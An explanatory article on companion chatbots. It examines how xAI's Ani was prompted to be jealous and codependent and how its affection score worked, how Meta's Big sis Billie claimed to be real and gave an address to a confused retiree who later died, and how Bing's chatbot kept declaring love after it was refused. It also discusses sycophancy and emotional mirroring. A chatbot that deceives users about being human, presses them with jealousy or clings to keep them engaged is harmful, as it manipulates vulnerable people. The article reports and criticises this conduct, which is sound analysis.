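# Companion chatbots with built-in personas, and limits on their romantic and possessive replies

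## What is a companion chatbot, and what is a default persona?

A companion chatbot is a conversational program that a company offers, or a person uses, for a continuing personal relationship rather than mainly for tasks. The relationship may be a friendship, a long role play or a romance. The best-known products built for this are Replika, an app that gives each user one customisable companion, and Character.AI, a platform with millions of characters. People also use general assistants as companions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which companies sell for work, study and everyday questions.

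Most companions have a persona, meaning a name, a history and a manner of talking. A default persona is one the company supplies, rather than one the user writes. Many personas, default or not, produce romantic replies, which court the user, declare love or treat the user as a partner. Some also produce possessive replies, which express jealousy, claim the user exclusively or press the user not to leave. Whether companies should limit such replies is disputed, and the case for a limit differs among three groups: minors, adults who chose a romantic companion, and adults whose chatbot courted them without being asked.

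### How a chatbot produces a reply

Every modern companion chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives the probability of each possible next word fragment. Engineers make one by adjusting billions of numbers until the function predicts well across an enormous body of human writing. They then adjust the numbers again, using examples of good replies and ratings of the model's own replies. This later stage, called post-training, gives the model its usual character and manners. In ordinary use, the numbers stay fixed whatever a user types.

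Everything specific to a companion and its user therefore has to reach the model as text, which the product's software assembles for each reply. The software starts with the system prompt, hidden text that tells the model who to be and how to behave. It then adds stored memory, which is notes saved from earlier conversations that the model would otherwise have no record of. Last, it adds the current conversation, ending with the user's latest message. The model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software picks a fragment, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end. This repeats with the longer text until the reply is complete.

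In a hypothetical case, the system prompt describes Mia, the user's girlfriend of two years, who is affectionate and quick to take offence. A memory note records that the user has a friend called Sam. The user writes that he is late because he was out with Sam. The model is then likely to reply with a jealous question, because characters like Mia often ask one in the stories people write. Nobody at the company wrote the question, and a different adjective in the prompt might have prevented it.

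Some newer companions can act without waiting for the user to write. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four task assistants. Both groups used the same mechanisms, such as memory files and timers that start the model while the user is away. The assistants used them to keep tasks going. The companions more often used them to store the model's guesses about the user and the relationship, to write an account of how the agent had spent the user's absence, and to send messages solely for the sake of the relationship. Feng and colleagues did not run the programs, and they left out commercial products with closed code, so their comparison shows what such designs allow, but not how a product such as Replika behaves. They also found that a limit written as a check in the code can block a message, while one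 written as an instruction in the prompt only makes the message less likely.

### Who writes the character

Sometimes the company creates the persona. xAI's Ani, an animated companion in the Grok app, and Meta's Big sis Billie each had a name and a manner before anyone used them. Replika is slightly different, because the company provides the companion and the user then shapes it.

On Character.AI, users write most of the characters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account of what they write, puts the platform at more than 20 million active users and 18 million characters. A creator must fill in a name and an opening greeting, and may add a tagline, a description and a longer definition. The platform feeds these fields to its language model, so they serve much the same purpose as a company's system prompt on other platforms. These user-written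 characters are not default personas in the strict sense because the company did not write them, although the person chatting with one usually didn't write it either.

Between April and August 2025 the researchers collected the public text of 5,761,412 characters. They analysed 2,468 of those in English, of which 1,468 were among the most popular and 1,000 were drawn at random. Descriptions set up an intimate relationship with the user for 63% of the popular characters and 51% of the random ones. The researchers coded 18% of the popular group and 9% of the random group as having an "unhealthy" attachment, based on words such as "jealous", "obsessive" and "overprotective". Violence or abuse appeared in 22% of the popular group and 12% of the random group, and an imbalance of power, such as a boss and an assistant, in 26% and 16%. The popular characters better reflect what users encounter,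 because they had a median of about 28.8 million message exchanges, against 796 for the random sample.

The researchers did not study the conversations, so these figures describe what creators wanted rather than what the model produced. Kieserman and colleagues also argue that much of this activity resembles romantic fiction more than companionship, and 8% of the popular characters belonged to the mafia or another organised crime group. A person who opens a chat with an obsessive crime boss has chosen him much as they would choose a novel. His popularity is good evidence that people enjoy possessive characters in stories, but weaker evidence that they want possessiveness from a companion they talk to every day about their own lives.

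A general assistant may have no built-in romantic persona. Some users deliberately create one by typing in a description and supplying the memory themselves. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified companions on top of general models. Nine described their companion as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before. In other cases, the romance develops through ordinary use, as affectionate exchanges accumulate in the text that the model continues. A model's gradual move away from its trained character during a conversation is known as persona drift. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) surveyed people with AI partners about their original intentions, and the options included getting help with work or a hobby as well as deliberately starting a relationship.

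It is hard to say how often the romance is unplanned. Gizmodo reported an analysis of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, in which only 6.5% of those in a relationship with a chatbot had meant it to be romantic. People who join such a forum are not typical chatbot users, and the figure doesn't show who made the first advance. Still, it suggests that some adults do end up in a romance with a chatbot without looking for one.

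### How many people use chatbots romantically

Survey estimates range from about 2% to about 75%, mostly because the surveys count different things. The strictest recent figure for adults comes from a US survey reported in Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). The polling firm YouGov screened about 4,000 adult internet users in May 2026 and classed 27% as "companion users". Of these, 9% had used AI for romantic chat in the previous six months, which is about 2.4% of American adults online. The 27% is a poor measure of companionship, let alone romance, because it includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement or personal advice, according to the survey's illustrated report, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026).

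Surveys that ask broader questions find higher rates. In November 2025, 6% of American adults said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with an AI chatbot, according to Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*. Talker Research, a market-research firm, asked about any "flirty or romantic" conversation, which would include a single joking exchange, and got 11%.

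Young adults report more romantic use of chatbots than adults overall. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, and 15% said they often chatted with an AI that acts like a committed romantic partner. "Often" was the top of a four-step scale that did not specify frequencies. The respondents came from commercial online panels filled to demographic quotas, not from a random sample. Such panels are less reliable for measuring uncommon behaviour, because a few careless or joking answers in every hundred can double a small percentage. The paper also cites a Gallup survey in which 10% of 18- to 28-year-olds had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. Judging from all these surveys, a few per cent of American adults, and perhaps one in ten of those in their twenties, seem to use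 chatbots as romantic partners, though the second figure is less certain.

Nearly three in four Americans aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions, and half used them regularly, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion. None of these figures measures romantic use. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which about one in five high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. That is not a rate of use, because several students can report the same relationship.

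Emotional support is another common use of chatbots. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (February 2026) reports that one in five American adults under 30 gets it from chatbots. In Britain, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. They mostly used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT (68%) and seldom used products designed for companionship (5%).

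People also use general assistants for romance. ChatGPT was the most common platform among the people Willoughby and colleagues surveyed. In the spring and summer of 2026, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had, or had once had, an AI partner as young adults. Six had found that partner in a general assistant. Three of them used ChatGPT, one used Grok, one used DeepSeek, and one used both Claude and Gemini. The other ten had used Character.AI, Replika or smaller services such as Nomi, Kindroid, CrushOn AI and Maoxiang. A sample of 16 volunteers can't be used to estimate market shares, but it shows the range of products in use, and a rule written only for apps that advertise companionship would miss a good part of that range.

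### Six sample replies

Arguments about limits easily go wrong when "romantic" or "manipulative" is used for every warm sentence a chatbot might produce. The six replies below are invented examples for comparison.

| | Sample reply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | "That sounds like a hard day." | Sympathy, with no claim about the chatbot itself |
| B | "I missed you while you were away." | A claim of feeling |
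| C | "I love you." | A claim of love, which invites the user to return it |
| D | "Nobody understands you as I do." | Exclusivity |
| E | "Why were you with Sam and not me?" | Jealousy |
| F | "Please don't go. I can't bear being without you." | Pressure against leaving |

Reply A is about the user's day, and a stranger could fittingly say it. Reply B is about the chatbot, and makes it appear to have had an inner life while the user was away. An ordinary chatbot runs no computation for that user between messages, so it could not have missed them during that time. The companions with timers that Feng and colleagues examined may have run some computation between messages, and may even have written a diary entry about waiting, but the entry doesn't establish whether they felt anything.

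C is the most plainly romantic of the six replies. It casts the relationship as mutual, which makes silence an awkward answer. D is not necessarily romantic, since a chatbot in the role of a friend or mentor could also produce it. It adds a comparison that puts everyone else in the user's life second. Many users would not find that comparison strange, since 39% of the companion users in Rainie and Husser's survey agreed that AI understands them better than most people do.

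E treats an evening with a friend as something the user must account for. It also requires Sam's name, which the model must get from stored memory or from something said earlier. F comes when the user is leaving and makes them responsible for the chatbot's supposed suffering, so that closing the app seems cruel.

Replies D, E and F are possessive, and C is not. A company could therefore forbid declarations of love but still allow a jealous "best friend", or forbid jealousy but still allow "I love you". The table does not rank the replies by harm. An adult who set up a romance may welcome C every night, while the same words could unsettle someone who had asked for help with a spreadsheet. None of the six replies is sexual, so a filter for sexual content will let them all through, even when the user is a child.

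## How does a company write a persona that acts as a romantic partner?

A company can get a chatbot to write "I love you" or "Why were you with Sam and not me?" by describing in plain English a character who would say such things. The best-documented example is Ani, a companion that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025. Ani is a cartoon woman with blonde pigtails and a short black dress who moves and speaks aloud during the conversation.

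### Ani's instructions

In 2025 Grok's website exposed the system prompts of Ani and several other personas, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The fullest copy is cyoungberg's *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, a file on GitHub that also contains settings for the software around the model. A second copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, has almost the same wording but includes text where the GitHub file has only placeholders, so it isn't simply a copy of that file.

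Both copies are unofficial, but Washington Post reporters obtained and verified source code from the website, and the lines on adoration, jealousy and explicit talk that Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin quote in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* match the copies. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* had already quoted "codependent" and "be explicit and initiate" in the week of the launch. The lines about talking like a girlfriend and about not asking whether the user is comfortable rest only on the unofficial copies, so they are a little less certain.

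The table sorts the main instructions by what they do and matches them to the six sample replies. The matches are inferences from how a model continues text, not test results.

| What the instruction does | Wording | Replies it makes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the character a human life | "You grew up in a tiny, forgettable town" | B, "I missed you while you were away" |
| Makes it a partner | "talk like a loving girlfriend" | B, and C, "I love you" |
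| Makes the need mutual | "codependent"; "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" | C; D, "Nobody understands you as I do"; F, "Please don't go" |
| Makes it jealous | "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS" | D, and E, "Why were you with Sam and not me?" |
| Has it move first | "Be explicit and initiate most of the time" | C, before the user has said anything romantic |
| Drops the check on comfort | "Avoid asking users if they are comfortable" | Any of B to F, with no pause for the user to decline |
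| Keeps the script in the background | "DO NOT MENTION UNLESS ASKED" | Any of B to F, with no hint that a company asked for it |

The prompt gives Ani a more detailed life story than flirting requires. She is 22, dresses like a goth, is secretly a nerd and grew up with a small dog called Dominus. The prompt also tells the model to talk about its daily life and plans, and to make itself "feel real and three-dimensional". It doesn't tell the model to claim to be human, but a character with a home town and a daily life has things to do while the user is away, so she can plausibly have missed him. The prompt also bans the phrase "digital realm", probably because the model overused it, since the same sentence bans "vibe". But the ban removes one way the model might have reminded people that they were talking to software.

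Some of the instructions in Ani's prompt conflict. She is supposed to talk "like you just met" and also to be the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend. If the user is rude, one line has her reply coldly and distantly, and another has her shout expletives. The prompt doesn't rank these lines, so the model may follow either one. Ani is also supposed to act on her feelings instead of saying them out loud, which should make a plain "I love you" somewhat rarer and a jealous scene more common.

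The prompt doesn't mention the user leaving. If Ani begs someone to stay, the model has added the begging itself, because possessive and codependent characters in fiction often behave that way. So a company that deleted only the lines about jealousy might still get reply F, because the word "codependent" would remain in the prompt.

The instructions on intimacy deserve more attention than the sexual wording, which got most of the headlines. The prompt tells the model to initiate romance without waiting for the user to ask, and not to check whether the user is comfortable, because such questions feel "unnatural". They often do, but they also give a reluctant user an easy chance to say no without having to interrupt.

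Carlos, a married user who had been talking to Ani four or five times a day, told the chatbot that he wanted no more intimate conversations. He told the New York Times that it swore at him, expressed jealousy, and acted insulted when he reminded it that it was an AI (Conger, *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*). His account matches the instructions in Ani's prompt almost exactly, but it is one user's recollection, without a transcript.

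Ani's published prompt has no instruction about the user's age. When Ani launched, a TechCentral columnist told it she was a 44-year-old mother of three, and it kept calling her "babe" and "handsome". It still flirted when she restarted the chat and posed as a young child.

Six sections of the prompt, including the one on love and jealousy, have "DO NOT MENTION UNLESS ASKED" in their headings. There is an innocent reason for this instruction, since models sometimes recite their prompts mid-conversation, and it is not an order to lie. But only users who already suspect that the jealousy is scripted will think to ask about it.

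A prompt like this works only if the model will follow it, and companies often use post-training to make their models decline sexual role play. Former xAI employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that staff had once skipped sexual material when reviewing Grok's output so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 xAI had changed that practice, and one employee who worked on Grok's audio said the team regularly trained the chatbot on sexually explicit conversations.

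### The affection score

Ani's software also kept a score of how well the user was courting Ani, named the "romance meter" in the GitHub file. After an exchange, the software sent the conversation to a language model with a separate prompt to judge the user's approach from Ani's point of view and add or subtract points. The scoring prompt had three versions, for successive stages of the relationship.

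| What the user does | Neutral stage | Interested stage | Intimate stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says hello | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes ordinary conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows kind, creative curiosity about Ani | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Confides hardships or dreams | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes a light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Makes a sexual compliment | no separate rule | no separate rule | +5 to +10 |
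| Is "inappropriate" for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | no separate rule |
| Is rude | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |

The total score, from 0 to 100, changes how Ani sounds. Between 6 and 35, the software adds an instruction to answer in a happy, curious voice. From 76 upwards, the instruction is to use a "sexy velvety voice" and be open to sexual topics. If the score drops to 5 or below, the instruction is to use a voice that is "a bit sad". The second copy of the prompt confirms that the score reached the model, because it contains the "happy, curious" instruction where the GitHub file has a placeholder.

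Ani's prompt included the girlfriend and jealousy lines at every stage, whatever the user's score, so a user could hear devotion from the first day and still have a voice and an outfit to earn. In the GitHub file, a more revealing outfit unlocks at level 3, at 200 experience points, but the file doesn't explain how those points relate to the 100-point meter. Other accounts, including Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*, which describes posts from launch day, say the outfit unlocks at level 5. xAI may have changed the threshold.

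A score like this rewards users for staying because a high score takes time to earn. Someone who started at zero and averaged three points a message would need 26 messages to reach the intimate range. The scoring prompt for the middle stage also deducts points for repetition, so the user can't get there by pasting the same compliment repeatedly. A user who moves to another app, or deletes the history as Carlos eventually did, loses that progress.

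The table also shows that chatting about football or the weather earns nothing. Users earn points by flirting, flattering or confiding, which are also the things most likely to make them feel attached. Later accounts describe rewards for time as well. Conger, relying on online guides, mentions points for long conversations. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that, in tests in January 2026, time spent talking raised the relationship level and unbroken "streaks" of use unlocked clothing. Streaks give people a reason to open the app even when they have nothing to say.

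### Ani after 2025

The published prompt probably dates from Ani's first weeks, because the GitHub file lists Ani and the two red pandas, Rudy and Bad Rudy, but not Valentine, the male companion that followed. xAI may have softened the prompt soon afterwards. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a fan-site page from August 2025, describes the character as "subtly" possessive and "secretly" wanting to be the user's girlfriend, but it also calls her extremely jealous, so it is weak evidence of a rewrite. The page says users could by then shape part of the persona by customising how Ani greeted and answered them.

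Grok's companions were still giving possessive replies in January 2026. Common Sense Media's testers found that they also compared themselves with the user's real friends and presented themselves as more understanding than the people in the user's life, which is close to reply D. xAI has since changed its name, as SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) show, and released several newer versions of Grok, most recently Grok 4.7 in September 2026. A newer model can reply differently under the same instructions, so although the leaked text is good evidence of how xAI first wrote Ani, it can't establish how jealous Ani is in late 2026.

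### Big sis Billie

xAI openly presented Ani as a girlfriend. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wrote one of its personas as a sister, but the chatbot still flirted with users. The main account is a Reuters investigation by Horwitz (2025), *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*.

In autumn 2023 Meta introduced "Billie", an advice-giving older sister with the face of the model and television personality Kendall Jenner. It was one of 28 such characters, which Meta deleted within a year. Meta kept a variant called Big sis Billie on Facebook Messenger, with a different face and the same greeting, in which the chatbot called itself "your older sister and confidante". Users had made most of the other characters on Meta's platforms.

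Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old cook in New Jersey who had to retire after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. How he came across the chatbot Billie is unclear. Their whole conversation is about a thousand words long, and his first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo. According to his daughter Julie, every message from the chatbot after that was flirtatious and ended in heart emojis.

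Bue at first addressed the chatbot, Billie, as his sister. He suggested that it visit him in the United States and promised a wonderful time. The chatbot replied that he was making it blush, and asked whether he meant "a sisterly sleepover" or was hinting at something more. Horwitz reports that Bue never asked for romantic role play or initiated any physical intimacy, though a model could read his ambiguous promise as flirtatious. The chatbot could have responded to other things in his messages, which also said that he had had a stroke, was confused, and liked Billie.

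Bue then wrote that he was not going to die before they met. The chatbot answered by confessing feelings "beyond just sisterly love". This seems to have surprised Bue, because he proposed that they wait and see, and meet first. The chatbot offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. When he suggested visiting it instead, it replied that it was only a 20-minute drive away and could leave its door unlocked.

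Bue asked whether the chatbot, Billie, was kidding him, and then asked repeatedly whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked for the address, it gave him 123 Main Street, an apartment number in New York City and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss. Another reader might have found the street address suspicious, but Bue started packing for the trip.

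On 25 March 2025 his wife Linda and his daughter tried to talk him out of the trip. Linda hid his phone, and his son called the police, who told the family they could not stop him. That evening he hurried toward the station in the dark with a suitcase and fell near a car park on a Rutgers University campus, injuring his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

Meta disclosed at the top of the chat that AI generated Billie's messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, and next to the picture was a blue tick, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. Julie thought her father would probably have been deterred if the chatbot hadn't told him it was real. The transcript supports her view, since he asked several times whether Billie was real and asked for the address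 only after the chatbot said it was.

One death can't show how often such conversations happen, and most people would not have gone to that address. But four months later, a Reuters reporter tried Billie and other Meta personas and found that they routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the user firmly refused. They often suggested meeting in person, without prompting, and assured the user that they were real people.

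Horwitz does not report Billie's system prompt, so it's impossible to tell whether the flirting came from a hidden instruction or from the model's training. The label "sister" did not prevent it, and a rule that covered only characters advertised as girlfriends or boyfriends would not have applied to Billie.

### What Meta's rules allowed

Horwitz also obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots used it to decide which behaviour to treat as acceptable. The behaviour it allowed could therefore affect the model underneath every persona, including personas that users wrote.

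The standards permitted romantic and sensual conversation with children, and gave examples of acceptable role play with a minor. Meta's chatbots were open to anyone aged 13 or over. For adults, the standards permitted romantic role play. They also permitted false statements, because no policy required information to be accurate. They did not restrict a chatbot from telling users that it was a real person or proposing to meet them, the two kinds of reply that did most to send Bue to the station.

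Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it in August 2025, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". At that point the document still allowed chatbots to give false information and to engage in romance with adults. Meta declined to comment on Bue's death or to explain why its chatbots could initiate romance or claim to be real.

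The removal dealt with minors and did not help adults like Bue. The permission for adult role play covered his conversation, although he had never asked for a role play. As Horwitz describes them, the standards set different rules for minors and adults but had no separate rule for adults who had not chosen a romance.

### Greetings, avatars, notifications and payment

Much of the push toward romance in these products comes from outside the persona's description, and greetings are the simplest example. The GitHub file includes a line for Ani that greets returning users as "Just the person I was hoping to see". In Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature*, the companion called the reviewer "my favorite person" as soon as the app opened. When the reviewer returned after a break, it complained that time moved slowly without company, much like reply B.

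The app also offered the user prewritten messages. A button marked "Air kiss" sent "Give me a kiss", and others proposed going to a jazz bar or watching the stars. In a record of the conversation, these messages would look like the user's own requests, although xAI wrote them. Counting who made the first romantic remark can therefore understate how much of the romantic content came from the company.

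A company can also give the persona a body by adding an avatar. xAI's avatar Ani could blush, dance, undress and play the sound of a heartbeat. Euronews (2025) reported that Grok, when asked about the character, described an "affection system" in which the user's choices affect whether Ani blushes or sends a heart, though a chatbot's account of its own product is not very reliable. xAI collected biometric data from employees to teach its avatars to look and act like people in conversation, according to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report.

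Ani's instructions also cover silence, which is awkward in a spoken conversation. If the user's turn contains only an ellipsis, the model is supposed to continue its previous reply. Meta made a comparable choice about where to put its chatbot Billie, whose messages appeared at the top of Bue's Messenger inbox, in the same list as chats with family and friends.

Some products also send messages to users who aren't using the app. Common Sense Media found that Grok's companions sent push notifications inviting people to resume a conversation, including romantic and sexual scenes. xAI has a direct interest in users returning because it charges for access. It first offered the companions to subscribers of its paid SuperGrok plan, and in January 2026 full access still required payment. A subscriber who is attached to a companion such as Ani has one more reason not to cancel. Common Sense Media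 goes further and argues that the company would go out of business if users did not return, which is too strong because xAI also sells a general assistant.

The companies explain these choices differently. Musk predicted that the companions would raise the birth rate, and has said that they will help people strengthen their real-world connections. The published design does little to support this, since users earn no affection points for seeing other people, and a persona written as a jealous girlfriend makes it harder to mention an evening out. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that most people have fewer friends than they would like, and that digital companions would probably add to their social lives without replacing anyone. Alex Cardinell, founder of the companion service Nomi, told Conger that people who use a companion for romance also talk to it about other things, and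 that many of his users are divorced or widowed.

Current and former Meta staff gave Horwitz a more commercial explanation, saying that the content standards reflected the company's emphasis on engagement, meaning how much people use a product. Two of them described meetings in 2024 in which Zuckerberg scolded managers for launching companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. At xAI, two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk kept promoting a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. This aim is more explicit in the instructions for xAI's other companions than in Ani's. One tells the model to create a connection that leaves users "wanting more", and another tells it to add a question or a story if the conversation stalls.

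These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and none describes anyone deciding that jealousy in particular would keep users talking. Researchers have since measured whether clinging replies have that effect. A company that judges its chatbot by the seconds people spend with it will tend to keep whatever lengthens conversations, even if it didn't know in advance what would. Sexual content also appears to be popular. In June 2026, Bell's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* cited a report that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses made up well over half of traffic across all of Grok, not only its companions.

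Zuckerberg's reason would justify offering lonely people a friendly chatbot, but it does not explain why the chatbot should flirt. Linda Wongbandue made a similar distinction after her husband's death. She could see the point of an AI that helped people her age out of depression, but asked what right companies had to put romance into social media.

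## Why do language models declare love without being told to?

Meta may never have told its chatbot Billie to flirt. Language models learn from a lot of romantic writing, and companies then train them to be warm and agreeable. Their replies can therefore turn romantic even if nobody wrote a romantic persona, as in the best-known case, which involved a search engine.

### Bing's declaration of love

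In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chatbot, built on OpenAI technology, in its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours on Valentine's Day evening and published the transcript with his column, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). About an hour in, the chatbot told him that its name was really Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the project, and wrote, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you." Roose said he was happily married, but the chatbot contradicted him. When he mentioned a lovely Valentine's Day dinner with his spouse, it called the dinner boring.

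The transcript shows that the conversation built up to the declaration gradually, although Roose wrote that it came "out of nowhere". He had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide, and urged it to be as unfiltered as possible. He praised it for being honest and vulnerable with him. When it objected to his questions, he appealed to it "as a friend", and after they had quarrelled and made up, he asked whether they could be friends. By then the chatbot was ending many of its messages with several short questions, and in one message it asked whether he trusted and liked it. Roose replied that he did. The chatbot then called him one of its favourite users, told him that he made it feel alive, and asked if it could tell him a secret.

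Roose was testing the chatbot's limits, as he acknowledged, not flirting with it. But the conversation reads like a story about a lonely machine and its first sympathetic visitor, and in stories like that the machine often falls in love. According to Pringle's *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (2023), the chatbot even gave the usual motive, that nobody had listened to it before.

In a romantic scene, the likely next line is a romantic one. Post-training steers the model toward one character, the helpful assistant, but leaves parts of that character undefined. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a view of the assistant as a fictional character whose gaps the model fills with patterns from its training text. If a company hasn't decided how its assistant should respond to affection, it leaves the response to those patterns.

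The model's own replies also become part of the text it continues, so one declaration of love makes another more likely. This would explain why the Bing chatbot was so persistent. When Roose changed the subject by asking for help buying a garden rake, it gave him sensible advice with links, then went back to asking for his love. The hour of romantic conversation was still part of the text it was continuing.

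Language models work by continuing a text with more of the same kind, but the evidence that love stories in particular caused this declaration is only circumstantial. Roose suggested that the model might be drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, but he thought the exact reason might never be known. A proper test would compare a model trained on romantic fiction with one trained without any, which would be very expensive.

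### Microsoft's response

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had confessed its love, which suggests that the company hadn't written it a romantic persona. He thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed.

Microsoft gave a fuller explanation in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not designed. It gave two reasons: a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. Both fit the transcript, although Microsoft published no measurements to support them.

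Microsoft then limited each session to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explains that the software would clear the conversation's accumulated text at the end of each session. Microsoft could set such strict limits because most people found what they were looking for within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The same limits would make a companion app useless, since its users come for long conversations.

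### Training on approval

The people who rate replies during post-training tend to like those that are warm and agree with them. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and praise the user regardless of merit. A sycophantic model could give a romantic reply just by agreeing with a user who writes "I think you feel something for me too".

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often the company's chatbot, Claude, was sycophantic in personal conversations. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to search a million conversations from March and April 2026, and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships, which made up 12% of the total. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%.

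Pressure from the user seems to be part of the reason. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suspects that pushback and one-sided accounts make it harder for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic to stay neutral. A user who protests when a chatbot denies loving them applies the same kind of pressure.

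These figures measure advice about relationships between people, not how often Claude returned a user's affection, so the link from sycophancy to romance is an inference. The closest evidence in the data is that Claude sometimes helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. A model that helps a user read a colleague's text message this way might well help them read its own messages the same way.

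Anthropic also showed that the rate of sycophancy can change. Its researchers wrote artificial conversations containing the same kinds of pressure, had the model produce two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Other things also changed between the two versions, so Anthropic doesn't claim the new training data caused the whole drop.

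The researchers tested the newer model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had given sycophantic replies, as if it had written those replies itself. They consider this a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what is already in the conversation. This supports the idea that a romantic scene, once begun, tends to continue.

Sycophancy learned from training on approval is a good explanation for romantic replies that a user seems to welcome, but it does not explain why the Bing chatbot kept courting Roose. He told it that he was married and tried repeatedly to change the subject, and a merely agreeable model would have dropped the matter. When a chatbot keeps courting someone who has refused, it is more likely continuing the romantic scene already established in the conversation.

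### Mirroring the user's emotions

Companion chatbots also tend to answer emotion with the same emotion. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, measured this in more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations that people posted in 2022 and 2023 to Reddit forums for products such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. One model transcribed the screenshots, with about 90% accuracy, and another scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions. The researchers then estimated how much the chatbot's score rose with the user's.

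| Emotion | Rise in the chatbot's score for each 1-point rise in the user's | Chatbots' average compared with users' |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.33 | Higher |
| Love | 0.31 | No clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.19 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.17 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.12 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.11 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.09 | No clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.07 | No clear difference |

If a user's love score went from 0.1 to 0.6, the reply's love score would rise by about 0.15 on average. Replies therefore mirror the user's emotion only partly, and the effect was nearly three times as strong for love as for anger. Training on approval would produce this difference, but so would the affectionate personas common on these platforms, and the study can't separate the two.

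Chatbots did not express more love than users did overall, and they seem to have followed the users' lead. Chu and colleagues found that the user was the first to express seven of the eight emotions strongly. Sexual content followed a similar order. In the first turn of a screenshot, 674 users and 383 chatbots sent their first strongly sexual message. In the second turn, 295 users and 458 chatbots did.

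But the screenshots don't reliably show who started a romance. Half of them contain five turns or fewer, so they may leave out an earlier advance by the chatbot. People also post what is funny or shocking, and the models of 2022 and 2023 were much weaker than today's. The study is good evidence that companions of that period returned users' affection, but weak evidence that users expressed it first.

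Chatbots mirror their users' affection, but the cause is uncertain. People mirror each other, so a model could have learned it from human conversation as easily as from ratings. Mirroring matters in practice because small amounts of warmth can build up. A slightly affectionate message gets a slightly affectionate reply, which makes it easier for the user to write something warmer. After fifty exchanges, the conversation can be much more affectionate than when it began, without anyone having chosen that.

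### The Assistant Axis

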